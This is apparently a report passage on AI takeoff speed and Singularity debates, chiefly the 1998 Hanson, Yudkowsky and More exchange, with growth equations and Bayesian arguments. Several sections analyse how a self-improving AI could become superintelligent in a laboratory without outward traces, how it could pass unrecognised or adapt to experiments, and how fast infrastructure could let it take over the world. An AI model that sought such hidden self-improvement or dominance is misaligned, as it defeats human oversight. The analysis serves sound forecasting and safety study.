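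Both definitions combine how long a takeoff lasts with how much warning precedes it, so neither term fits a four-day takeoff that follows a decade of clear signs. A soft takeoff could also be well advanced before people agreed that it had started.

Vinge compared the precursors of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. This is a weaker claim than saying there would be no obvious precursors, since geologists can map a fault and estimate the risk over decades even though they cannot predict the day. It also fits his 1993 essay better, because the triggers he suggested would give very different amounts of warning. A hard takeoff might be the side effect of an innocent experiment, which nobody would be watching, or the climax of a military arms race, which would probably put outsiders on alert for years even if governments hid the details.

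He also listed signs that the Singularity was not coming, such as large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind the supply of faster chips. To make a soft takeoff more likely, he favoured public research on amplifying human intelligence. This work might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up and let many more people follow what was happening.

### How a smooth curve can outrun its observers

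Much of the difference between the two pictures comes down to how progress feeds back on itself. Let x be the capability of a technology, such as computing speed. If x grows in proportion to its own size,

dx/dt = kx,

then x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. Every doubling takes (ln 2)/k years, however large x becomes. This is exponential growth.

Now suppose that better machines also speed up the work of improving machines. The percentage growth rate then rises along with x. In the simplest case,

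dx/dt = kx²,

and the solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The first doubling happens when the denominator has fallen to one half, at t = 1/(2kx₀). The second happens when it has fallen to one quarter, after only half as much additional time. Each later doubling again takes half as long as the one before, and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). If the first doubling takes two years, the limit is at year four. This is hyperbolic growth, and Solomonoff's equation behaves in nearly the same way once c is large.

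| Years from start | Exponential, doubling every 2 years | Hyperbolic, first doubling in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 4.0 | 400 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, described a series of ever-faster doublings in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Researchers who are themselves computers take two years to double computer speeds. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite.

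Robin Hanson attacked the assumption behind the series in a mailing-list debate (selected posts are collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He argued that if the speed of progress depends on all of humanity's thinking power, hardware should have improved long before it did, and its doubling time should have tracked the tripling of world population since 1930. If it depends only on the people doing hardware research, the doubling time should have fallen in proportion to their number. He believed it had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also did not expect doubling the number of researchers the following year to halve the time to the next doubling.

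Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument". He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. But he thought the scenario pessimistic, because it left out new technologies and any improvement in the quality of thought.

Hanson's evidence counts heavily against the exact series, and so do Kurzweil's figures. At one doubling every three years, computers doubled about thirteen times between 1910 and 1950. A hyperbola starting with a three-year doubling in 1910 would have become infinite in 1916. But these records describe research by humans, whose brains did not get faster. Adding people to a field also differs from speeding up everyone in it, because larger groups duplicate work and struggle to coordinate. Solomonoff had argued that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times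 as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail. Even so, a faster researcher would have to wait for chip factories and experiments.

According to the appendix to Kurzweil's book, growth that follows dx/dt = kxᵃ reaches infinity in a finite time whenever a is greater than 1. If a is 1.1 and the first doubling takes two years, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last, and x reaches infinity in about thirty years, compared with four years if a is 2. A small difference in the strength of the feedback can therefore turn a soft takeoff into a much faster one.

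Kurzweil chose a double exponential curve, which lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. His formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The doubling time shortens as the years pass rather than with each doubling, so x stays finite at every date. He rejected the hyperbolic version because the matter and energy available for storing knowledge appear to be finite and because the double exponential fitted his data.

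Physical limits prevent infinite growth, but growth can still be very fast. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* pointed out that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. Suppose the resistance grows with x and stops x at 1,000 times its starting value, so that dx/dt = kx²(1 − x/1,000). With the other numbers unchanged, x still reaches 500 within about ten days of the fourth anniversary.

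A curve with no jumps can therefore rise faster than observers can track it. In the table, hyperbolic growth is the slower of the two in the first year, and the curves meet again at year two. An observer with good yearly data could still tell them apart, because the hyperbolic growth rate climbs from 33 percent in the first year to 50 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third. Dividing 1 by each yearly value gives 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, a straight line that reaches zero at year four. Someone who knew the right equation could forecast that date from the first two figures. Without the equation, those figures would fit many gentler curves. Publication delays would make matters worse, since a statistical office that released its figures six months late would announce a fourfold increase when the true increase was already eightfold.

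## Does rapid change have to pass through the economy? The exchange of 1998

The curves of the early Singularity writers describe computing power and numbers of researchers. In September 1998, Vinge's critics and admirers argued for two weeks about a separate question, whether the rest of the world would change at the same speed.

Hanson (1998) organised the debate, and in his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* he complains that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and anyone could then join in on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would free humans from ageing and other biological limits. The economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian were among those who did not comment,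 so the economic arguments came mostly from Hanson and the philosopher Max More.

### Hanson's model of investment

Hanson had published his own analysis, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), that June. In it he asks what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. Growth requires capital, by which he means anything that helps make products people want, from a factory to a musician's skill. People can use capital to make products now or to make more capital. Technology determines how good the available investment projects are, and human nature, in his account, determines how high a return people demand before they postpone consumption.

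All the rates in the model are yearly. Consumption per head grows at rate g and population at rate n. Investors receive a return r, while A is the full return on capital, including benefits that go to other people. The share of the return that investors keep is i, and s is the share of capital that goes into making more capital. People discount the future at a rate p, about 3 percent, and a measures their aversion to risk, which Hanson sets at about 1. Then

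r = p + ag

r = iA

g + n = sA.

The first equation describes how people who expect to be richer later demand a higher return for giving something up now. The second accounts for investors who create benefits they cannot charge for, such as ideas that competitors copy. The third sets total growth equal to the share of capital reinvested times the return on it. Technology enters through A, which falls as people invest more, because they fund the best projects first.

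Combining the equations, with a equal to 1, gives

r = (p − n)/(1 − s/i).

The important quantity is s/i, the savings fraction adjusted for the share of the return that investors keep. While s/i is low, r stays close to p − n, and better technology mainly leads people to save more. Hanson calls this the slow growth mode. As s/i approaches 100 percent, saving has little room left to rise, so better technology raises returns and growth instead. This is the fast mode, in which growth has no upper limit in the model.

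Hanson estimated the fraction for four dates from historical growth rates. The last three rows of the table illustrate how his estimates would continue if the fraction rose by 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly its pace since 1825, and population growth stayed at 1.4 percent.

| Year | Savings fraction, s/i | Return, r | Total growth, g + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 13% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 1825 | 34% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
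| 1905 | 50% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 1995 | 68% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 2055 | 80% | 8% | 6% |
| 2105 | 90% | 16% | 14% |
| 2150 | 99% | 160% | 158% |

Hanson concluded that existing trends might bring the fast mode in about a century and a half. People would see growth rise for generations before it exploded. For this to happen, population must grow by less than 3 percent a year (the paper prints this inequality backwards), and investments must on balance benefit people other than the investor. If they did not, i would be 1 or more, and s/i could reach 100 percent only if people saved everything.

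The date is the weakest part of the paper. The 1750 figures come from two countries, and Hanson warns that the figure for growth per head is very crude. He also derived the savings fraction from growth, so extending it in a straight line already assumes that growth will rise roughly hyperbolically. Since 1995 the trend has reversed. World output has lately grown by a little over 3 percent a year and population by less than 1 percent, which puts the fraction at about 60 percent.

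### Why one technology would rarely be enough

Hanson's argument against a sudden jump applies at any date. Suppose all the world's possible investments are ranked from best to worst. People fund them in order until the next one would return less than they demand, and the return on the last project funded sets the market rate. If that return is 5 percent and a new technology raises the return on some of the best projects from 20 percent to 200 percent, the last project still returns 5 percent, so the market rate does not change.

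Hanson argues that the 200 percent projects need not raise growth, because hardly anyone owns the right to a project in advance. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it very attractive opportunities, but rivals had earlier raced for that position, and raced harder because it was so valuable. In such a race, investors start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, even if everyone would gain more by waiting, and competition eliminates the extra profit. Hanson limits this argument to technologies that investors anticipate. A laboratory with an advance that nobody expected would have no rivals to race, and might keep an extraordinary return for some time.

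In the first equation, growth per head equals the market return minus 3 percentage points. For consumption per head to double in a year, the least profitable project still considered worth funding would have to return about 103 percent. A technology could raise returns that much only by improving almost every kind of capital across the world economy.

Bottlenecks make this harder, because production needs land, energy, specialised workers, distribution, courts and regulatory approval, and a huge improvement in one of these usually helps the final product only a little. Hanson wrote that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the effect would be minor at first, because most of what consumers paid for was transporting it. Computer hardware was getting cheaper much faster than anyone could train people who understood both computers and the work the computers were meant to do. He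 thought it hard to avoid the conclusion that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a very widely useful technology.

This is a good argument against expecting one new product to double world output in a year. It also implies that such growth would be hard to hide, since returns would rise everywhere and borrowing would cost more. But the model treats all capital as identical, so it cannot represent a single laboratory getting far ahead of everyone else. It leaves open whether a machine could become superintelligent while the economy grew by 3 percent a year.

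### More's "Surge"

More reached a similar conclusion without equations. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned whether superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He argued that a faster mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and that a community of people could keep up with it by dividing the work. He conceded that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively fast improvements.

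Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, More expected its effects to be continuous. To change anything, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Physical changes would take time unless robotics and nanotechnology, the construction of objects molecule by molecule, were already well developed. As the new minds joined the economy, they would speed up the rest of it a little. More called this a "Surge" and cited the slow payoff from business computing as a precedent.

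The size of the Surge would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. In More's view, a lone superintelligence would make little difference to overall progress. If superintelligence came from a closer union of people and machines, which he considered the most likely route, it could spread quickly and change would be faster.

More's argument shows that a superintelligence would face delays, but not how long they would last. A machine that wrote excellent software could earn money online and hire people to do physical work, so its partners might delay it by weeks in some fields and decades in others. Vinge doubted the assumption that a superintelligence would depend heavily on others. He thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure.

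### Yudkowsky's answer

In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. His reply concerns a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite its own code. Its intelligence depends on how much computing power it has and how efficiently its code uses that power. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code, which in turn makes it more intelligent. Yudkowsky expected a long delay until the program understood its own design, followed by a "sharp snap upwards".

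Yudkowsky argued that because human programmers are clumsy, the first seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain to reach a low level of ability. If it then made its code as efficient as the brain, its existing abilities would occupy only 1 percent of its hardware, leaving 99 percent for new ones. It could improve enormously this way without buying more hardware or finding customers. If programmers instead wrote efficient code from the start, the AI might run on little hardware and stay at the human level for years, though he thought ten years was the limit.

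The next day Hanson asked Yudkowsky why an isolated machine should find a long series of easy improvements when nothing else had. He argued that people try the easy improvements first, so later ones get harder, and that large gains are rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. Above all, he wrote, "growth is social," meaning that the whole world economy improves together, including the ways people have found to change themselves and their institutions.

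Yudkowsky answered that none of these cases involved a mind redesigning itself. Evolution shaped human brains, whereas a seed AI would redesign itself. He argued that each gain in intelligence either is or is not enough to produce the next, so progress should consist of stalls and jumps.

The contrast is less sharp than Yudkowsky supposed. Suppose a machine's first improvement adds 10 percent to its starting ability, and each later improvement is 0.9 times as large as the one before. After ten improvements it has gained 65 percent, and it can never gain more than 100 percent. If each improvement is instead 1.1 times as large, the gain after ten is 159 percent and has no limit. The machines' long-run gains differ greatly, but neither machine has made a sudden leap by the tenth improvement. How fast they progress depends on how long each improvement takes, and Yudkowsky had no measurements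 of that.

Yudkowsky also rejected Hanson's use of economic growth as the measure. Hanson had described the dispute as one about "explosive growth" of the world economy, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not "know or care about" that. He expected a specific event, the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times the raw power of a human mind. He thought analogies with economic growth or the printing press were worthless, even those that favoured his side.

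Yudkowsky's objection to the measure is reasonable. A program rewriting itself on computers it already has produces nothing for sale, so its progress would not appear in output figures. The same disagreement came up on the list that December, when Hanson told another member, Billy Brown, that economic trends showed no steady acceleration over the previous half-century. Brown answered that he had meant technological progress, which may not appear in such data. But anyone who rejects output as a measure needs another one, and Yudkowsky did not propose one that outsiders could check.

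In a post of 18 September, included in the selection by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that with the computing power of one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later.

This estimate relies on what Yudkowsky called fast infrastructure, meaning a technology, such as nanotechnology, that could quickly manufacture vast amounts of computing power. By his own account he had only an amateur's understanding of nanotechnology, and he took the word of Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised it. Hanson asked Yudkowsky for a technical analysis of the timing and implied that he had so far seen only "suggestive prose". The criticism was fair, because Yudkowsky had described a way for a machine to improve without the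 economy but had not shown in his posts why the last stage should take an hour rather than a decade.

### Finney's "social shear"

Hanson (1998) had opened the discussion of timing in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* by testing Vinge's argument against economic history. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that economic growth had risen greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth.

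Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking to matter. Finney (1998) expected their total power to overtake that of all human brains within a few decades and perhaps eventually exceed it by a factor of billions. Hanson answered that even if growth then followed computing power, output might double only every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Doubling every two years means growing about 41 percent a year, roughly twelve times the rate in 1995, so even Hanson, though sceptical, was allowing for unprecedented growth.

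Finney also suggested that economic growth might be the wrong thing to measure. Laboratories could produce new ideas far faster than society could adopt them, because people are conservative and have already invested in older equipment. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide past each other, and added that such strain often ends catastrophically.

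Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited growth.

If Hanson is right about absorption, economic output is a poor guide to what laboratories can do. Suppose they produce 100 useful ideas a year and firms can adopt 20. If the laboratories speed up tenfold, firms still adopt 20. They may choose better ones, so growth may rise somewhat, but most of the acceleration would not show up in economic statistics. Hanson's reply is therefore a good reason to expect slow economic change, but also a reason to think that a rapid advance in research could go unseen. It also leaves Finney's worry unanswered, because a small group could use a dangerous idea that no firm had adopted.

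Yudkowsky thought shear described the present better than the future. He believed unstable systems tend to go entirely one way or the other, so fast infrastructure under superhuman control would take over the whole world or none of it, not just the rich countries. This again assumes that the machines could build what they needed without much help.

### Growth against the spread of knowledge

The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg raised a related question in his comment on Vinge. If each advance helps its owners make the next, and technology grows faster than knowledge of it spreads, then groups that start slightly ahead will pull further ahead. He asked whether one small group might dominate all the others, or whether trade, publication and imitation would limit the differences.

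Sandberg gave no equations, but a two-group example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. The leaders' technology grows at a fixed rate g each year. The followers only copy, and each year they close a share d of the gap that existed at the start of the year, here 20 percent. The ratio of the leaders' technology to the followers' then settles at 1 + g/d.

| Leaders' growth per year | Leaders' level relative to followers' | Years by which followers lag |
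|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 times | 4.8 |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 4.3 |
| 100% | 6 times | 2.6 |
| 900% | 46 times | 1.7 |

Faster growth leaves the followers fewer years behind, but each of those years contains more progress. Steady growth, however fast, therefore keeps the leaders' relative lead limited as long as the followers can copy them. The lead increases without limit only if the leaders' growth rate keeps rising, as in an intelligence explosion, or if the copying stops.

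The example also shows that a sudden acceleration among the leaders would not be visible in the followers' own use of technology during the first year, though it would be later. Suppose the leaders have long grown by 10 percent a year and then begin to double every year. In the first year the followers still advance by 10 percent, because they are copying what existed before the change. They advance by 35 percent in the second year and 61 percent in the third. By the end of the third year, the leaders have reached eight times their level before the change.

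Sandberg had several reasons to expect knowledge to keep spreading. New products seemed to be reaching people faster. In Sweden, mobile phones had been a luxury for the rich in the 1980s, but now a sizeable share of the population owned one. He argued that even an advanced group gains by specialising and trading with others. As knowledge grows, he added, a project needs specialists from more fields, so a group that wants to get far ahead in everything has to keep recruiting. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy.

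This last argument is the strongest reason in the exchange to doubt that one laboratory could break away. But it assumes that the specialists are human. If a machine could learn every field and run as many copies, a much smaller group could supply its own experts. The phone example is limited too, because phone companies wanted to sell to everyone. A laboratory that kept its best system for its own research would give followers far less to copy.

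### The premise on each side

Hanson's argument depends on AI being one input among many, but labour goes into almost every project. In an essay that Finney (2004) reposted as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson observed that 70 percent of world income pays for human labour, so machines able to do nearly all human tasks could speed up growth enormously. Finney asked how this fitted with the 1998 paper. A likely answer is that such machines would meet the paper's condition, because they would raise returns on almost every project. Hanson was already moving towards this view in October 1998, writing of the "big growth speedup implications" of a new model of machine intelligence. Such growth could be fast, but it would also be widespread, because firms would still have to build the machines and put them to work.

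Hanson's and More's arguments both require a powerful AI to remain dependent on people for ideas, money, materials and labour, and to get them no faster than those people can supply them. Yudkowsky's argument requires the AI to find most of its improvements in its own code, and then to build whatever else it needs without outside suppliers. If only the first of his conditions holds, so that software can improve itself but factories stay slow, an AI could become superintelligent in a laboratory with little outward sign, but it would then face the delays More described.

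## Transitions that leave few outward traces

The delays More describes apply to a superintelligence that wants to change the world outside its laboratory. Others in the 1998 exchange considered transitions that most people would never notice, or would notice but not recognize for what they were.

### A small group beyond view

The physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. He wrote that a small group might pass "beyond view" and that everyone else would "barely be aware" of it. He did not think the group could cut itself off completely. It would still need basic goods and protection from envious neighbours, its power and equipment would sometimes fail, and it could command physical power only by dealing with other people.

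These claims are hard to reconcile. People can hardly envy a group they have not noticed, and if the group buys electricity and suffers breakdowns, its suppliers could notice it. They might not know what the electricity was for, just as Truman came across the Manhattan Project's factories without learning their purpose. An AI company that keeps its best system to itself also has to buy chips and power.

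Vinge disagreed with Benford only about the group's dependence on others. Minds with their own infrastructure would need no suppliers, but their power stations and factories would take up land and give off heat. A self-sufficient group would therefore leave fewer records of dealings with outsiders, but it would be easier to spot in satellite images unless it stayed very small.

If Benford's event really left the rest of humanity unaffected, it would be a Singularity only for the few people inside it. It would not be a transition for everyone else, because economic growth would not have changed and the same people would still be making the main decisions. A hidden group would matter more if it started making those decisions. People would then see its effects, although they might attribute them to somebody else.

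### A transition that has already happened

Vinge also took seriously the possibility of a transition too gentle to feel like one. He had in mind *Metaman*, a 1993 book in which Gregory Stock argues that transport and communications have joined people into a larger organism over the past century. Stock thinks this happened much as it did half a billion years ago, when some single-celled creatures came to depend on one another so closely that they became animals.

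In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, a largely approving review of Stock's book, Moravec describes this organism as keeping its memory in minds, libraries and data banks. Travellers, letters and electronic messages serve as its nerves. It makes most decisions through many separate market, political and technical choices. The mass media might be its consciousness, since they can quickly turn the world's attention to one issue. Moravec thought Stock greatly overstated how long people would remain important to the organism, since automation was already pushing them out of productive work. He also worried that having only one organism concentrates all the risk in one place.

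Everything Stock describes is plainly visible. Two people could agree about every ship, cable and letter and still disagree about whether together they form an organism, so better observation would not resolve the disagreement.

In a post of 16 September 1998, which Finney and colleagues reprint, Vinge called this scenario a very "gentle" takeoff. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said it happened centuries ago.

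Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, had argued three days earlier that firms and markets were already superhuman. He had heard that no one person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Excel, yet companies produced both. The head of a company has an ordinary human mind, but their decisions draw on far more thinking than one mind could do. Sullivan credited this to language, money, writing and law, which let people form, rearrange and dissolve large organisations.

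He then asked what would change if people's minds could be linked directly. Individuals might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", but organisations would work much as before, only more efficiently. An economist might observe "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". In this extreme case, output figures would not reveal the transition, but it would be obvious to anyone who looked beyond them.

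The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, dates the event more precisely. He writes that the Singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He goes through the features people expect of a Singularity and finds that each has already occurred:

- technology grew exponentially and unpredictably
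- human life changed in disorienting ways
- old limits of space and time disappeared
- people embraced a fusion with machines
- vast, inhuman systems for processing information arose and kept expanding

The systems he means are markets and bureaucracies.

People who place the transition in the past disagree widely about when it happened. Stock's organism formed within the last century, while the man at the conference put the transition centuries ago. Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* uses Shalizi's claim as its title but describes two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. All of these people know roughly the same history, so they must disagree about what counts as a Singularity.

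Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human intelligence to drive progress. Sullivan meets this requirement by counting a company as a mind. Shalizi does not meet it, since he says that markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". His essay also does not show that a transition can go unseen, because he considers the one he describes plainly visible. He is right that a transition occurred, as this report defines the term, and few historians would object, but this does not settle whether machines will bring another.

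Sullivan's later post of 18 September compares past and future better. He pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so technology had been amplifying intelligence for some time. He expected computers to take over more of the work but saw no reason why the result would be explosive rather than merely exponential. If firms are superintelligent, their history suggests that superintelligence can exist for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

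### A transition nobody recognises

For planning purposes, Vinge's post divided the future into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a null case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". The null case includes both a world in which machines never surpass people and one in which they do, perhaps with great consequences, but nobody can tell.

Vinge ranked the scenarios from most to least likely, while admitting that betting on them was foolish:

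1. a very hard takeoff in a network of many small, interconnected processors
2. no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity
3. the amplification of human intelligence, tied with Metaman

None of the four scenarios Vinge named is a secret project in one laboratory, but he wrote that intelligence amplification might "sneak up on us" from research that did not seem relevant to the public. Such research could be published in full, and outsiders would still miss its importance because they saw it as medicine or office software.

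Hanson had hoped for a claim definite enough to criticise. He replied the same day that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his views on how soon or how fast.

This was fair about the timing, but Vinge had offered a test for his second scenario. In his replies to the invited comments, he suggested "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If effectiveness equals the number of times hardware power has doubled, going from 20 doublings to 30 makes hardware about a thousand times as powerful but software only 50 percent more effective. Vinge did not claim that this was a true law, and proposed watching how people built large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept to deterministic software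 engineering, but a Singularity was more likely if they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology. Today's language models, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit the latter description fairly well.

No such test exists for the part of the null case in which people cannot recognise the transition, but Vinge described how it might happen. The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the commentators, had compared the relationship between superintelligent machines and people to that between people and bacteria. People and bacteria each have some claim to dominate the Earth, and each mostly leaves the other's niche alone. Vinge liked the comparison and added that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as a mind and might take it for another force of nature.

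A creature can respond sensibly to a mind without recognising it as a mind. Finney had pointed out on the list that butterflies are quite good at avoiding people, although they understand a person only as a possible threat. People in Vinge's example might learn to live with the effects of a superhuman mind while explaining them as weather or market fluctuations. But unlike butterflies, people investigate forces of nature. They would probably become suspicious if the mind adapted to their experiments, though they might mistake it for a force of nature indefinitely if it ignored them.

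Recognition of a transition also depends on the observer, and the people best placed to follow it from inside might be the least impressed by it. Mike Lorrey argued on the list that the Singularity is a horizon that nobody reaches, because people who become more intelligent can see further and still think of themselves as ordinary humans. A member writing as den Otter answered that the emergence of superintelligence would be a real event at a fixed date. Vinge agreed that people who became greater than human might see a horizon and "might take it in stride". He still preferred "singularity", because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

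### Civilisations that depart

Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* begins long after a transition has ended. Its characters have spent up to fifty million years inside "bobbles", which Kirkus Reviews describes as impenetrable spherical force fields in which time stops. They come out to find that humanity vanished in the twenty-third century, and nobody knows why.

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the book *Singularities* (2013), sets out the characters' rival theories of why humanity disappeared, including alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. One character instead points to the progress people had made before the disappearance. He argues that they had become able to increase intelligence itself, so within decades they could have achieved any goal that anyone could state clearly. He concludes that humanity passed through a Singularity rather than dying out. Finney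 noted that the cause seems to be a telepathy-like technology that was joining people into a group mind, rather than advanced AI.

An empty planet is about as conspicuous a trace as a transition could leave. The survivors know that something enormous happened but have no physical evidence of what it was. Every theory predicts an empty Earth, so they cannot use the emptiness to choose between theories, and the character's argument depends entirely on the trend before the Earth emptied.

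The futurist John Smart proposed a similar departure as a theory about the real universe. Prisco (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, summarised an early version in which a civilisation leaves space-time soon after it becomes able to contact others. This would explain why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations even if intelligent life is common (the Fermi paradox). In Smart's fuller account, *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), advanced civilisations pack their computing into ever smaller and denser regions of space instead of spreading outwards, and eventually reach something like a black hole.

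Smart argues that this happens everywhere because the universe develops somewhat like an embryo, with a few outcomes fixed in advance. A reader of *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) objected that development can look more reliable than it is because embryos with serious defects die early. Smart replied that mature organisms really are more stable. Even if he is right about organisms, the comparison does not show that civilisations have a life cycle. He concedes that there is little science to prove or disprove some related beliefs, including the belief that machine life is inevitable and will be more ethical than biological life.

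The hypothesis requires almost every civilisation to behave the same way. If 1,000 civilisations each had an independent 99 percent chance of departing before becoming visible from afar, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Smart therefore needs a physical constraint that binds nearly all of them, not just a common preference.

He does propose tests. Each civilisation's radio and television signals should stop when it enters its own singularity, and its planet should later become undetectable. Planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the older civilisations would be. The planets are the better test, because a civilisation that destroys itself would also stop transmitting. The Long Now Foundation (2007) recounts that Vinge described a world without a Singularity in which nuclear war breaks out on a "bad afternoon"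 and humanity dwindles to extinction. He already thought in 1998 that self-destruction would explain the Fermi paradox better than the Singularity.

Other versions of the idea differ in how much evidence they would leave. *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, an article in Scientific American, suggests that the most advanced civilisations would look like nature through a telescope but would still produce waste for astronomers to find. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats the paradox as a problem about people's ability to detect intelligence and attributes the silence to an "unconstrained" transcension.

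Bostrom, by contrast, predicted in his 1998 comment on Vinge, with what he called a reasonable degree of confidence, that a superintelligence would send out a spherical wave of space colonisation at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Anyone on the planet where such a wave began would notice it before long. He also disagreed with Vinge's suggestion that alien civilisations were too strange for anyone to interact with.

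The faster a wave of expansion travelled, the less warning distant observers would get. If the wave starts D light-years away and moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, its light arrives D/v − D years before it does. From 1,000 light-years away, a wave at half the speed of light gives 1,000 years of warning, and one at 99 percent gives about ten. An empty sky is therefore fairly good evidence against slow waves nearby but weaker evidence against very fast ones.

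### How much silence proves

An obvious objection to many of these scenarios is that nobody can test them. If a transition leaves no traces, the evidence looks the same whether it happened or not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far the objection goes. Let T mean that a transition has happened and N that observers have found no traces. Then

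P(T | N) = P(N | T) P(T) / [P(N | T) P(T) + P(N | not T) P(not T)].

Finding no traces is evidence against a transition only to the extent that the observer expected a transition to leave them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts by giving a transition a 10 percent chance. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of finding no traces if it happened and a 95 percent chance if it did not. The last figure is below 100 percent because an ordinary boom can look like a trace. If she finds nothing, the probability of a transition falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.855), or about 3 percent. But if a transition would leave no traces 90 percent of the time, the probability barely changes, to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.855), or about 10 percent.

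Under the rule, someone who finds nothing cannot keep the original belief by replacing the 30 percent with 90 percent afterwards. Suppose the 30 percent was an average over two kinds of transition: open ones, which would leave no traces 10 percent of the time, and hidden ones, which would leave none 90 percent of the time. Hidden transitions then account for a quarter of the original 10 percent belief.

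| Possibility | Probability before looking | Chance of no traces | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open transition | 7.5% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Hidden transition | 2.5% | 90% | 2.5% |
| No transition | 90% | 95% | 96.6% |

The search nearly rules out an open transition, but it makes a hidden one no more or less likely than before.

Silence can also be evidence that something has happened, if it replaces an earlier signal. Smart's test for radio signals works this way, and so did Flerov's reading of the physics journals in 1942. Suppose Flerov gave a secret American bomb project a 10 percent chance, and thought the leading researchers would stop publishing on fission with 80 percent probability if it existed and 5 percent if it did not. Their silence would have raised his estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent. This inference requires knowing how much they had published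 before.

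## One project or the whole economy: the debate of 2000-2014

The number of traces a transition leaves depends partly on whether it happens across the whole economy or within a single project. Between 2000 and 2014, much of the dispute about takeoff was over which of these to expect. Hanson argued that the transition would happen across the whole economy, starting from the longest record of growth he could find.

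### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits a curve to world output over the past two million years. The figures here come from his May 2000 revision. Most of the 54 data points are from the economist Brad DeLong (1998). Nobody recorded output for most of this period, so DeLong inferred it from population. When people live close to subsistence, a little more income lets the population grow faster, so the population's growth rate gives a rough idea of income per head. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, which start with about ten thousand humans two million years ago.

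He assumed that the economy has passed through a few growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. A faster mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and eventually outgrows the older one. If the older mode produces x and the newer one y, then in his model

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

The exponent a sets how abruptly one mode gives way to the other. If a is 1, the two outputs add up. If a is large, the total nearly equals whichever output is larger, so growth switches suddenly. If a is close to 0, the switch is very gradual. Hanson chose the values that best fit the data, measuring errors in the logarithm of output.

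| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152 times | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 2.4 |
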